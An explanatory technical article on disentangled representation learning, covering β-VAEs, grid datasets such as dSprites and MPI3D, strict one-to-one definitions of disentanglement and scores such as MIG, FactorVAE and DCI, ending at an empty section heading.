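# Why strict definitions of disentanglement fit datasets with predefined factors and not natural data

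## Factors of variation, learned representations and datasets with known factors

In disentangled representation learning, a branch of machine learning, a neural network takes in an observation, such as an image, and computes a short list of numbers that describes it. Researchers call the list *disentangled* when different numbers track the separate causes of the image's appearance, such as an object's size and its colour. The strictest definition requires a one-to-one match between numbers and properties. This is easy to state and check for images that researchers generated from a list of properties they chose in advance. Ordinary photographs, recordings and texts come without such a list, which causes most of the problems with the strict definition.

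Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Bengio, Courville and Vincent's *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of methods for learning useful descriptions of data. A *factor of variation* is a property that differs between data points and helps determine what the camera or microphone records. In the review's example, the light sources, the shapes of the objects and the materials of their surfaces all affect the same pixels in an image. One object's shadow can fall across another and look like an edge that neither object has. Raw pixels are an *entangled* description because each pixel depends on several factors at once, and the hope was that a network could learn to separate them. A network could instead learn to ignore whatever does not matter for one task, but a feature that ignores lighting may work well for face recognition and be useless for guessing the time of day. Since nobody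 knows which task will come next, *Representation Learning* recommends separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

Researchers still want separated factors for much the same reasons. If each number in a representation stands for one property, a person can read the representation and can edit a generated picture by changing a single number. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists both among the main motives. Another motive is transfer to new situations. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical program that picks shape, colour and size separately, so it can make small green apples, small red ones and big green ones. A classifier that uses only the number for shape should keep working when the colours and sizes change. Fairness is also a motive, for instance in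 *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021). A protected attribute such as sex is presumably easier to keep out of a decision if it has its own number. Some of these benefits have not been demonstrated. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) looked for evidence that later tasks would need fewer training examples and did not find it.

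### The assumed process and the networks that reverse it

Nearly all of this work assumes that data arise in two steps. First, the factor values c = (c₁, …, c_K) come from a probability distribution P(c). Then a second process turns those values into an observation x according to P(x | c), the probability of each possible observation given the factor values. In a simple rendering program, the second step involves no chance, so the same factor values always give the same pixels. Locatello and colleagues also built versions with randomness in this step, for example by placing the shapes on random patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*.

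A rendered image is made in two steps, by drawing values for the factors and then passing them to a renderer. For a photograph of a street, we observe only the image x, and the two steps are an assumption, because nobody drew a value for "amount of traffic" and rendered the scene from it.

A learned representation is an attempt to recover the factors from the observation. An *encoder* is a network that computes a vector z = (z₁, …, z_M) from the observation. This vector is the *representation*, and each of its coordinates is a *latent dimension*. A *decoder* is a network that produces an observation from z. The architecture does not tie z₁ to c₁, and M need not equal K. In an autoencoder, the two networks are trained together to reproduce the input. The narrow layer between them, called the bottleneck, stops the autoencoder from simply copying the input (*Advances in Variational Inference*,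 2017). Higgins and colleagues, for instance, compressed images of 4,096 pixels into ten latent dimensions.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, gave this design a probabilistic form, the variational autoencoder or VAE. For each latent dimension its encoder outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single value. The network draws a random value from the bell curve that these two numbers define, and the decoder has to rebuild the image from the noisy result. (When researchers speak of the representation of an image, they usually mean the vector of means.) Training maximises the following quantity, with β set to 1:

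E_q(z|x)[ log p(x | z) ] − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z | x) stands for the encoder's bell curves and p(x | z) for the decoder. The first term is large when the decoder gives the original image a high probability, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from a fixed reference distribution p(z), called the prior. It penalises information in the code, because a code that contained no information about the image could match the prior exactly and make the divergence zero. The prior is usually a standard bell curve in each dimension, with all dimensions independent of one another. Such a prior is *factorised*, meaning that p(z) is the product p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_M).

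Higgins and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, kept the formula but raised β above 1, which increases the penalty on the information the code carries, and called the result the β-VAE. They hypothesized that if the data came from independent factors, a network with limited capacity and pressure towards independent dimensions might learn an efficient code with a separate dimension for each factor. They knew that independence alone was too weak a condition. Principal component analysis, a much older statistical method, also produces uncorrelated dimensions, and those do not in general line up with the factors. High values of β also often make the reconstructions blurry.

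Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, suggested why latent dimensions might line up with the factors. When capacity is scarce, the network uses it where it improves the reconstruction most. For a white shape on a black background, that is the position, because drawing the shape a few pixels off causes a large reconstruction error. They checked this with a simplified model that received the true factor values and a limited information budget, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At 3.1 nats the model reproduced only the position. It also reproduced scale by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Factors thus warrant different amounts of precision, and a VAE can set precision only separately for each dimension, so it is best to encode each factor in its own dimension. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't explain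 why two equally important factors would separate. Horizontal and vertical position seem to be such a pair, yet Higgins and colleagues found latent dimensions that followed exactly those two axes.

A *latent traversal* is the field's standard way to picture what a latent dimension represents. The researcher encodes one image, changes a single latent dimension in small steps (typically from −3 to 3), holds the others fixed and decodes each step. If only the object's size changes across the decoded images, that dimension seems to represent size. Burgess and colleagues ran traversals on images of a blurred dot that could move in two directions. An ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latent dimensions, and its traversals showed sudden jumps and occasionally two dots. With β at 150, the network used two dimensions and the dot moved smoothly. On flat shapes, Higgins and colleagues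 reported one dimension for each direction of movement and one for scale. Even in this showcase result, rotation took up two dimensions, which behaved roughly like the cosine and sine of the angle. Traversals also have to be judged by eye, and each one covers only the neighbourhood of its starting image.

These models are now mainly of historical interest. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 of them, using the β-VAE and five related methods, and found that random seeds and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The set of test images that came with the models has lasted better.

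### Datasets built as grids

The best known is *dSprites* (2017), by Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, a collection of small black-and-white pictures that they made as a "unit test" of disentanglement. Each picture shows one white shape. It can be a square, an ellipse or a heart, at 6 scales, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, so the size of the dataset is a plain multiplication:

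3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images

The factors in the grid are statistically independent because the designers included each combination of values once, though the same factors need not be independent elsewhere. For example, a third of the pictures show a heart, a sixth have the largest scale, and one eighteenth show a heart at the largest scale, which is one third times one sixth. Knowing that a picture shows a heart therefore does not help predict its scale, and the same holds for any other choice of factors. Matthey and colleagues also list colour as a sixth factor, but its only value is white. They made the steps between neighbouring values as small as they could while keeping all the images different. This may have helped the early models, since Higgins and colleagues saw preliminary signs that the β-VAE did better when the factor values lay closer together.

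Other datasets follow the same plan. Burgess and Kim's *3D Shapes Dataset* (2018), usually called Shapes3D, shows one object in a simple coloured room. Cars3D consists of rendered car models and comes from Reed and colleagues' *Deep Visual Analogy-Making* (2015), which is about changing one image in the way that two others differ. SmallNORB, described in Huang and LeCun's *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0* (2005), predates the debate about disentanglement and was used for research on object recognition. MPI3D comes from Gondal and colleagues' *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019).

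| Dataset | Kind of image | Factors, with the number of values | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Drawn flat shapes | Shape 3, scale 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 |
| Shapes3D | Rendered object in a room | Floor colour 10, wall colour 10, object colour 10, scale 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 |
| Cars3D | Rendered cars | Three factors, among them the car model and the rotation angle (24) | 17,568 |
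| SmallNORB | Photographed toys | Category 5, toy within the category 10, lighting 6, camera elevation 9, turntable angle 18 | 48,600 stereo pairs |
| MPI3D | Robot arm, photographed and in two simulations | Two arm joints with 40 each, shape of the object 6, its colour 6, its size 2, colour of the background 3, height of the camera 3 | 1,036,800 in each version |

Two of the five datasets consist of photographs rather than renderings, so a lack of realism does not fully explain how the five differ from natural data. For the MPI3D photographs, Gondal and colleagues built a closed platform with a robot arm that held 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras. A rotating table changed the background colour. The arm moved each of its two joints through 180 degrees in 40 steps, and the cameras recorded every combination. The photographs have the same factors, values and grid as the two simulated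 versions.

Gondal and colleagues called their dataset the first real-world 3D dataset of this controlled kind, and they list SmallNORB as not real-world in their comparison. But SmallNORB's images also started out as photographs. In *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) describe putting 50 real toys on a turntable, with the table, camera arm and lights under computer control.

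For the question of whether anyone can state and check a one-to-one match between factors and latent dimensions, then, the line seems to run between controlled and uncontrolled data. A *controlled dataset* in this sense is one whose makers set every listed factor to chosen values, with a renderer or with a motor. They also know the value of each factor for every image, and these *factor labels* are what a check needs. (Whether a network trained on renderings also copes with photographs is a separate matter.)

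Much of the control consisted of keeping everything else constant. Gondal and colleagues covered their platform with black sheets to keep out stray light, and mounted the objects so that no axis of symmetry lined up with a joint of the arm. Otherwise the arm could have turned an object without any visible change, and images that looked the same would have had different labels. LeCun and colleagues painted all their toys the same bright green to remove differences in colour and texture.

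Even so, a label's name can be misleading. Each toy had its own starting position on the turntable, so an angle of zero may mean "facing left" for one animal and "facing 30 degrees to the right" for another. The recorded factor is the angle of the table, but a viewer would notice the direction the toy faces, which depends on both the angle and the toy.

### Photographs that nobody controlled

CelebA, a large collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, is the usual contrast to datasets with predefined factors. Nobody set the pose, lighting or hairstyle before each picture was taken. One could add age, expression, glasses, make-up, background and type of camera to this list of factors, but there is no way to tell when the list is complete. Nor could anyone collect every combination of factors, since that would require pictures of the same face at every age and with every shape of jaw.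 Among the combinations that do appear, some are more common than others. Träuble and colleagues give the example of foot length and body height, which are correlated in photographs of people even though anyone can imagine changing one without the other.

Researchers also trained the early models on natural images, and judged the results by looking at traversals. Gondal and colleagues note that CelebA allows only qualitative evaluation. Higgins and colleagues found latent dimensions in their CelebA model that seemed to follow skin colour and image saturation. Along a third dimension, the face changed from an elderly man into a younger woman, and they counted this as a discovered factor, labelled "age/gender". On dSprites, a dimension that changed scale and rotation together would count as entangled, because the dataset's grid lists scale and rotation separately. CelebA has no such grid, so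 whether the dimension captures one factor or mixes two depends on how someone chooses to list the factors.

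## The strict definition of one latent dimension for one factor

The most familiar wording comes from Higgins and colleagues, who write that in a disentangled representation "single latent units are sensitive to changes in single generative factors" and react little to changes in the others. They credit this definition to the 2012 review by Bengio and colleagues, as several later papers do. In the review's section on disentangling, Bengio and colleagues observe more loosely that factors tend to change independently, and only a few at a time from one moment to the next, but they do not tie each factor to a coordinate. Different groups later made this broad aim precise as a one-to-one rule, each in a different way.

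### Two directions that come apart

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) groups the definitions by whether they start from the latent dimension or the factor. In the definition it attributes to Bengio and colleagues, a change in one latent dimension corresponds to a change in only one factor. In the one it attributes to Kumar's and Locatello's groups, a change in one factor changes only one latent dimension.

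*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) defines disentanglement as one latent dimension for one factor. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) uses a slightly looser definition. It requires a "highly sparse change" in the representation when a factor changes, and a factor may occupy several dimensions as long as those dimensions encode no other factor.

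The two directions sound like the same requirement, but a simple example separates them. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, imagine a dataset of rectangles that differ in length x and width y (so x is a number here and not an image). Suppose an encoder computes

z = (x, x², y, y³)

Each of the four latent dimensions depends on only one side of the rectangle, so the code meets the requirement that each dimension encode one factor. It fails the requirement that each factor be encoded in one dimension, because making the rectangle longer changes both x and x².

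The opposite failure can occur with only one latent dimension, for instance z = x + y. Changing the length or the width moves only one dimension, but it is the same dimension for both. Using z also loses information, because a 5 by 3 rectangle and a 4 by 4 square both get the code 8.

### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

*Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) names the two directions and adds a third property. A representation is *modular* if each latent dimension carries information about at most one factor. It is *compact* if each factor is associated with only one or a few latent dimensions. It is *explicit* if a simple function, such as a linear one, recovers the factor values from the representation. Eastwood and Williams independently proposed nearly the same three properties and called them disentanglement, completeness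 and informativeness. The word "disentanglement" can therefore mean either the whole idea or just modularity.

Explicitness is needed because a code can be modular by leaving out factors. An encoder that kept only the length of each rectangle, for example, would never mix length with width. Almudévar and Ortega define explicitness more weakly than Ridgeway and Mozer, requiring only that the representation retain all the information about the factors, however hard it is to extract. Suppose an encoder numbered the 18 combinations of shape and scale in dSprites from 1 to 18 and stored that number in one latent dimension. This would meet the weaker definition, since both factors could be recovered without error, but not the stronger one, since a linear function could not recover the scale. Each factor would be encoded in a single dimension, but that dimension would not be modular because it would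 encode both.

The table applies the three properties to some codes for the rectangles, with explicitness in the weaker sense.

| Code | Modular | Compact (one dimension per factor) | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3y, −x) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (x, x², y, y³) | Yes | No | Yes |
| (x + y, x − y) | No | No | Yes |
| x + y | No | Yes | No |

The strict definition requires all three, with exactly one dimension per factor. Ridgeway and Mozer, however, would drop compactness from the definition. They grant that it makes a representation easier to interpret, but argue that one number captures the structure of some factors badly. They also expect a network to train more easily if it can store a factor redundantly, because many solutions are then equally good. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, add that a single dimension is unlikely to describe something as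 complex as a facial expression or the phonetic content of speech.

The disagreement over compactness matters only when a representation has more latent dimensions than factors. If the two numbers are equal and the representation is modular and explicit, each factor needs at least one dimension and no two factors can share one. Each factor therefore gets exactly one dimension, so the representation is also compact.

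### The definition as a matrix of derivatives

For a precise version, we can treat the whole path from the factor values c to the representation z as one function, z = h(c). The *Jacobian* of h is the table of its partial derivatives, ∂zᵢ/∂cⱼ. Each entry gives the rate at which latent dimension i moves when factor j changes and all the other factors stay fixed. For the code (x, x², y, y³), the Jacobian is:

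| | Change in length | Change in width |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| x² | 2x | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 |
| y³ | 0 | 3y² |

Modularity means that no row has more than one non-zero entry, which is true here. Compactness means the same for the columns, and here each column has two. Under the strict definition the Jacobian is square, with exactly one non-zero entry in every row and every column, and these entries stay in the same places for all factor values. Renumbering the latent dimensions then makes the matrix diagonal, which is why people describe it as "diagonal up to permutation". The same condition in terms of functions is

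zᵢ = hᵢ(c_π(i)) for every i

where π is a permutation, meaning a reordering of the factors, and each hᵢ is an invertible function of one variable. This form also covers a factor such as shape, which takes separate values and has no derivative.

*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) uses essentially this definition and represents it as an *entanglement graph*, which links each factor to the latent dimensions that depend on it. The representation is completely disentangled if each factor is linked to exactly one dimension and each dimension to exactly one factor. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the same criterion to the parameters of a physical system, requiring the graph's table of links to be an identity matrix, possibly with its rows reordered. Locatello and colleagues call two sets of variables "completely entangled" when every entry of the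 Jacobian between them is non-zero almost everywhere. Many representations fall between these extremes. For example, one might isolate colour but mix size with position. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement* classes such cases as partial disentanglement.

### Which changes are harmless

An encoder cannot infer that a dataset's makers listed scale second or measured it in centimetres, so a workable definition has to allow some differences between z and c. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) describes three standard classes of allowed change. An encoder *identifies* the factors up to a given class if h belongs to that class. The paper's running example is an electrical circuit with four factors: ambient temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V.

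| Allowed change | General form of h(c) | Example for the circuit | Disentangled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | PDc, where P reorders the factors and D rescales each one | (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) | Yes |
| Elementwise invertible functions | (h₁(c_π(1)), …, h_K(c_π(K))) | (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) | Yes |
| Invertible affine map | Ac + b, where A is any invertible matrix | A applied to (T, R, I, V), so that every dimension mixes all four | Not in general |

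Rescaling is a special case of both wider classes. Elementwise functions count as disentangled because each latent dimension still depends on one factor, though they can make that factor hard to use. The function tanh, for example, is almost flat for large inputs. Its values at 5 and 6 differ by less than 0.0001, so a little noise would make those two temperatures indistinguishable.

An affine map has the opposite profile. A linear function recovers every factor from the representation perfectly, so the code is explicit even in Ridgeway and Mozer's stronger sense, but a single dimension may mean nothing by itself. Whether this matters depends on the use. A classifier that reads the whole vector can undo the mixing. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, give an example where the mixing does harm: a household robot has to slide a cup to the left without disturbing a nearby knife.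 Suppose its two latent dimensions are

z₁ = (cup + knife)/√2 and z₂ = (cup − knife)/√2

where "cup" and "knife" stand for the positions of the two objects. Solving for the positions shows that raising z₁ by 1, with z₂ fixed, moves the cup and the knife by about 0.71 each. To move the cup alone, the controller has to change both dimensions in the right proportion, and for that it has to know how they mix.

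### Independent latent dimensions can still be entangled

Wang and colleagues include the word "independent" in the definition they call intuitive. They note that most models and scores treat both the factors and the latent variables as statistically independent. Independence is a separate property from the one-to-one match, and neither guarantees the other.

The robot's code already shows one half of this. Let the two positions be independent, each with a standard bell-curve distribution. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(cup² + knife²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The code (z₁, z₂) is a rotation of the positions combined with a mirror flip, so z₁² + z₂² = cup² + knife² and the density keeps its form. The two latent dimensions are therefore as independent as the positions were, yet all four entries of the Jacobian are non-zero. As Zheng and colleagues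 point out, no test that looks only at the distribution of the latent values could detect the difference. (Locatello and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, which limits what a network can learn from unlabelled data.)

If the factors are dependent, latent dimensions can be correlated even when each one matches a single factor. For example, if one latent dimension equals a person's foot length and another equals their height, the Jacobian is diagonal, but the two dimensions are correlated because taller people tend to have longer feet.

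Experiments also give little reason to use independence as a substitute for having one dimension per factor. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports no strong correlation between how dependent the latent dimensions were and a score for having one dimension per factor. Measurements of independence also depend on which codes are used. In more than 14,000 trained models, Locatello and colleagues found that the training methods removed correlations between the dimensions of the randomly sampled codes, but the dimensions of the mean codes remained correlated.

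### What the definition presupposes

The strict definition requires a list of factors, and whether a code meets the definition can depend on that list. Sepliarskaia and colleagues note that diagonal and width describe their rectangles as completely as length and width do. The code (length, width) is perfect for the original list but entangled if the factors are diagonal and width. For example, a rectangle with length 4 and width 3 has a diagonal of 5. If we hold the diagonal at 5 and increase the width to 4, the length has to shrink to 3, so changing one factor changes both latent dimensions. Sepliarskaia and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the list and its meaning are fixed in advance.

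The factors must also vary independently, or at least separately. Carbonneau and colleagues ask for full statistical independence but acknowledge that real data rarely have it, since the colour of a fruit depends on its type. Modularity requires this independence when it is defined in terms of information. Almudévar and Ortega explain that a latent dimension that encodes only the shape of a banana still carries information about its colour, because most bananas are yellow.

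The Jacobian form has a weaker requirement, that one factor can change while the others stay fixed. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) compares such factors to sliders, each of which can move through its whole range wherever the others are set. The circuit of Joshi and colleagues does not meet even this requirement. Its four factors have only two degrees of freedom, because voltage equals current times resistance and resistance depends on temperature. The voltage cannot change while the current and resistance stay fixed, so the corresponding derivative has no meaning.

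Each factor must also fit on one coordinate. Size can, for example, because its values lie along a line. Checking that the latent dimensions match the factors requires factor labels.

Matthey and colleagues built dSprites with most of what the strict definition requires, including known factors, a complete grid of their combinations and stored labels. Scale, horizontal position and vertical position each vary along a line, and three points on a line can represent the three shapes, even though the shapes have no natural order. The remaining factor, orientation, does not fit on a line.

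### Orientation as a test case

The orientations in dSprites run from 0 to 2π, a full turn, so they form a circle, while a latent dimension is a line. If the latent dimension equals the angle, it jumps at 2π, as Carbonneau and colleagues note. A heart at 359 degrees looks almost the same as a heart at 1 degree, but their codes lie at opposite ends of the range.

Whatever function of the angle it uses, a single dimension must either jump somewhere or, at some angle, give a heart and the same heart upside down the same code. Suppose the code f(θ) changes continuously all the way round, and let D(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + π) be the difference between the codes for opposite orientations. Half a turn later the two orientations have swapped places, so D(θ + π) = −D(θ). Because D is continuous and changes sign, it must be zero at some angle, where two opposite orientations have the same code.

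Encoding orientation in two dimensions, sin θ and cos θ, avoids both faults. Ridgeway and Mozer use this example to argue against compactness, because the pair preserves the natural similarity between orientations. The β-VAE's two dimensions for rotation were roughly this pair. Each dimension depends only on orientation, so the code is modular. It fails the strict definition only because it uses two dimensions for one factor.

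Symmetry causes a second problem, which extra dimensions do not solve. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, and an ellipse looks the same after half a turn. Any pixel difference between two such squares in dSprites would come from how they were drawn. *Unsupervised Object Representation Learning using Translation and Rotation Group Equivariant VAE* (2022) presents a model that estimates rotation without labels, and a plot of its estimates against the true angles clearly shows the symmetries of the three shapes.

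These symmetries rule out a modular and explicit code for the full range of angles. Suppose some latent dimensions depend on orientation but not on shape. A square looks the same at 0 and 90 degrees, so these dimensions have the same values at both angles. Because they do not depend on shape, they must also have the same values for a heart at 0 and 90 degrees. Those two hearts look different, but the code cannot distinguish them. Recovering the heart's angle requires an entangled dimension, one that depends on both shape and orientation.

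Researchers have repaired the orientation factor in two ways. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, merged the labels that symmetry makes equivalent, so that squares at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees share one label. The labels then match what is visible, but hearts have orientations that squares lack, so the factors no longer form a complete grid. Zheng and colleagues instead limited the orientations to a quarter turn. This keeps the grid and turns the circle of orientations into an interval, but it removes three quarters of the heart's orientations.

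Shapes3D has a milder version of the problem. Three of its six factors are the hues of the floor, wall and object. Hues run in a circle from red through green and blue back to red, so these factors do not fit on a line either.

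## Scores for the strict definition and the labels they need

A trained encoder rarely meets the strict definition exactly, so researchers score how close it comes, usually from 0 to 1. Before such scores existed, they relied on latent traversals, which Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, considered too slow and subjective for comparing models. Carbonneau and colleagues sort the later scores into three families, all of which compare the latent dimensions with known factors. The first measures which dimensions stay constant when a factor is held fixed, the second estimates how much information each dimension carries about each factor, and the third measures which dimensions a trained predictor relies on.

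### Guessing which factor stayed fixed

Higgins and colleagues published a score together with the β-VAE, and it works as follows:

1. Pick a factor at random, for example scale.
2. Draw pairs of images that share the same scale, with all other factors random.
3. Encode both images of each pair, take the absolute difference in every latent dimension, and average these differences over the pairs.
4. Give the averaged vector to a linear classifier, which has to guess which factor the pairs shared.

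The β-VAE score is the classifier's accuracy over many repetitions. If one dimension encodes only scale, its average difference is zero whenever the pairs share a scale, so the classifier can easily identify scale as the shared factor. Locatello and colleagues used two batches of 64 images for each vector of average differences.

Kim and Mnih found that a model can get a perfect β-VAE score without a dimension for every factor. One of their β-VAEs, trained on dSprites, had a dimension each for horizontal position, vertical position and scale, but none for orientation. It still scored 100% on those four factors. When the pairs' differences in all three dimensions were well above zero, the classifier could identify orientation as the shared factor by elimination. A linear classifier can also combine several dimensions, so mixing factors within a dimension does not necessarily lower the score.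 Carbonneau and colleagues constructed a code in which every dimension was an equal mix of two factors, and it also scored perfectly.

Kim and Mnih's replacement, the FactorVAE score, gives the classifier much less information. The researcher draws a batch of images that all share one factor value, divides each latent dimension by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, and finds the dimension that varies least within the batch. The classifier's only input is the number of that dimension, and it predicts the factor that most often went with that dimension in the training batches. If no dimension encodes orientation, no dimension reliably varies least when orientation is fixed, and the score drops. The FactorVAE score also takes seconds to compute, whereas one evaluation of the older score took Kim and Mnih about half an hour on a graphics processor.

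The FactorVAE score still tolerates a lot of mixing. Sepliarskaia and colleagues tried this code for three independent factors with standard bell-curve distributions:

z₁ = 0.5c₁ + 0.4c₂ + 0.5c₃

z₂ = 0.4c₁ + 0.5c₂ + 0.5c₃

z₃ = 0.4c₁ + 0.4c₂ + 0.6c₃

The score was 1 even though every dimension depends on all three factors. Holding c₁ fixed removes about 38% of the variance of z₁ but only about 24% of the variance of z₂ and z₃, so z₁ tends to vary least. For a score of 1, a dimension only needs to depend on a factor somewhat more than the other dimensions do.

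### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, did away with the classifier. Their score uses the *mutual information* I(zᵢ; cⱼ), which is the amount by which knowing latent dimension zᵢ reduces the uncertainty about factor cⱼ. The total uncertainty about the factor is its entropy, H(cⱼ). For each factor, they take the most informative dimension and subtract the information in the runner-up:

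MIG = (1/K) Σⱼ [ I(zᵢ₍ⱼ₎; cⱼ) − max over i ≠ i(j) of I(zᵢ; cⱼ) ] / H(cⱼ)

where i(j) is the most informative dimension for factor j. Shape in dSprites has three equally common values, so its entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the best dimension carries 1.2 bits about the shape and the next best 0.4, shape contributes a gap of 0.8/1.58, or about 0.5.

The mutual information gap (MIG) measures compactness. Carbonneau and colleagues encoded angles by their sine and cosine and got a MIG of 0, because the two dimensions are equally informative about the angle. The code that uses a single number for the 18 combinations of shape and scale gets a MIG of 1 even though it is not modular, because that number carries all the information about both factors and no other dimension carries any.

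Kumar and colleagues had earlier used a similar gap, called SAP, based on how well a regression predicts the factor from each dimension alone. For continuous factors the regression is linear, so SAP can be low when a dimension depends nonlinearly on its factor. Sepliarskaia and colleagues set each latent dimension equal to the fifteenth power of its own factor. This function is invertible, so the code meets the strict definition, but SAP was only 0.32.

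Mutual information allows for such curves, but it is harder to estimate. The usual method sorts the values into bins and counts how often each pair of bins occurs together, so the result depends on the number of bins. *GDLAM* (2026), which describes a method for training robots, uses 20 bins per continuous variable to compute Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score. This score uses the same table of mutual information, but measures whether each dimension is informative about only one factor.

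### The DCI scores

Eastwood and Williams gave each of their three properties its own score: D for disentanglement (modularity), C for completeness (compactness) and I for informativeness. They train one predictor per factor to predict the factor's value from the whole representation. The predictor can be a lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They then measure how much each trained predictor relies on each latent dimension.

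These numbers form the *importance matrix* R. The entry Rᵢⱼ is the importance of dimension i for predicting factor j, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, an extension of the original scores, give the formulas as follows, here in the notation used so far:

Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

D = Σᵢ ρᵢ Dᵢ, with ρᵢ = (1/K) Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ

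Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_M Rᵢⱼ

C = (1/K) Σⱼ Cⱼ

Each sum with a logarithm is a negative entropy. The entropy is 0 if all the importance is in one place and 1 if it is spread evenly, so Dᵢ is 1 for a dimension that matters for a single factor and 0 for one that matters equally for all. The weight ρᵢ is larger for the dimensions that the predictors used most. Informativeness is 1 minus the average prediction error, after rescaling.

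Suppose three latent dimensions encode two factors, with these importances:

| | Scale | Position | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| z₂ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| z₃ | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Dimensions z₁ and z₃ each serve one factor, so D₁ = D₃ = 1. For z₂, the shares are 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. With two factors the logarithm has base 2, and

D₂ = 1 + 0.25 · log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 · log₂ 0.75 = 1 − 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19

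The weights are half the row totals, namely 0.45, 0.2 and 0.35, which gives

D = 0.45 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.19 + 0.35 · 1 ≈ 0.84

We compute completeness from the columns, using logarithms to base 3 because there are three dimensions. The scale column (0.9, 0.1, 0) gives 0.70, the position column (0, 0.3, 0.7) gives 0.44, and the completeness score C is their average, 0.57. The code is fairly modular but much less compact, mostly because the predictor for position relies on two dimensions.

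The entropy can give surprising values when there are many factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues imagine 11 factors and 11 dimensions, where each dimension has importance 0.8 for its own factor and 0.02 for each of the others. They consider this a good code, but D is only 0.6. (One could reply that a fifth of the importance is going to the wrong factors.)

A more serious problem is that the importances for a factor are scaled to add up to 1 even if the predictor is useless, so D and C can be high when the representation contains no information about the factors. When Carbonneau and colleagues gave the lasso version pure noise, both scores were above 0.3. Informativeness should reveal such cases, so readers need to consider it alongside D and C.

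The choice of predictor also strongly affects D. Eastwood and colleagues computed the scores for the raw pixels of the MPI3D photographs, treating each pixel value as a latent dimension. On the same pixels, D was 0.84 with random forests and 0.22 with small neural networks. Informativeness was above 0.95 with both predictors, so it did not reveal the discrepancy.

### How hard the factors are to read

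Informativeness with a powerful predictor shows whether the representation contains the factors at all, and not how easily a user can get at them. *DCI-ES* adds a score for this, explicitness (E). The researcher trains a series of predictors of growing capacity, for instance random forests with deeper and deeper trees, and plots the prediction error against the capacity. For factor j,

Eⱼ = 1 − Aⱼ / [ ½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best) ]

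Here Aⱼ is the area between the error curve and its lowest point, κ is the capacity, ℓ_base is the error of an uninformed guess and ℓ_best is the lowest error possible. If the smallest predictor does as well as any other, the area is zero and E is 1. If the error falls in a straight line from ℓ_base to ℓ_best as capacity grows, E is 0.

Eastwood and colleagues tested the scores on a code that mixes the true factor values of MPI3D evenly with a linear map. Using neural networks as predictors, starting from a linear one, they measured D = 0.13 and C = 0.22, while I and E were both 1. How easy a code is to use also depends on the predictor. With random forests, E fell to 0.72 because a tree splits on one dimension at a time, which makes a mixture harder to undo.

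They also created 14 simple tasks from the factors of MPI3D and solved them with small predictors, using 30 learned representations. With linear predictors, E had a correlation of 0.96 with average performance, and D and C correlated much more weakly. For a user who reads the whole vector, then, having one dimension per factor seems to matter less than having factors that are easy to read. The tasks favour E, though, because half of them were weighted sums of the factors, which a linear predictor can get from any linear mixture.

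In the ideal case, the DCI scores test the strict definition. Eastwood and colleagues prove that if M = K and D, C and I all equal 1, each latent dimension is an invertible function of its own factor. The proof assumes that a dimension gets zero importance exactly when the predictor ignores it, which some common importance measures do not guarantee.

### The mean correlation coefficient

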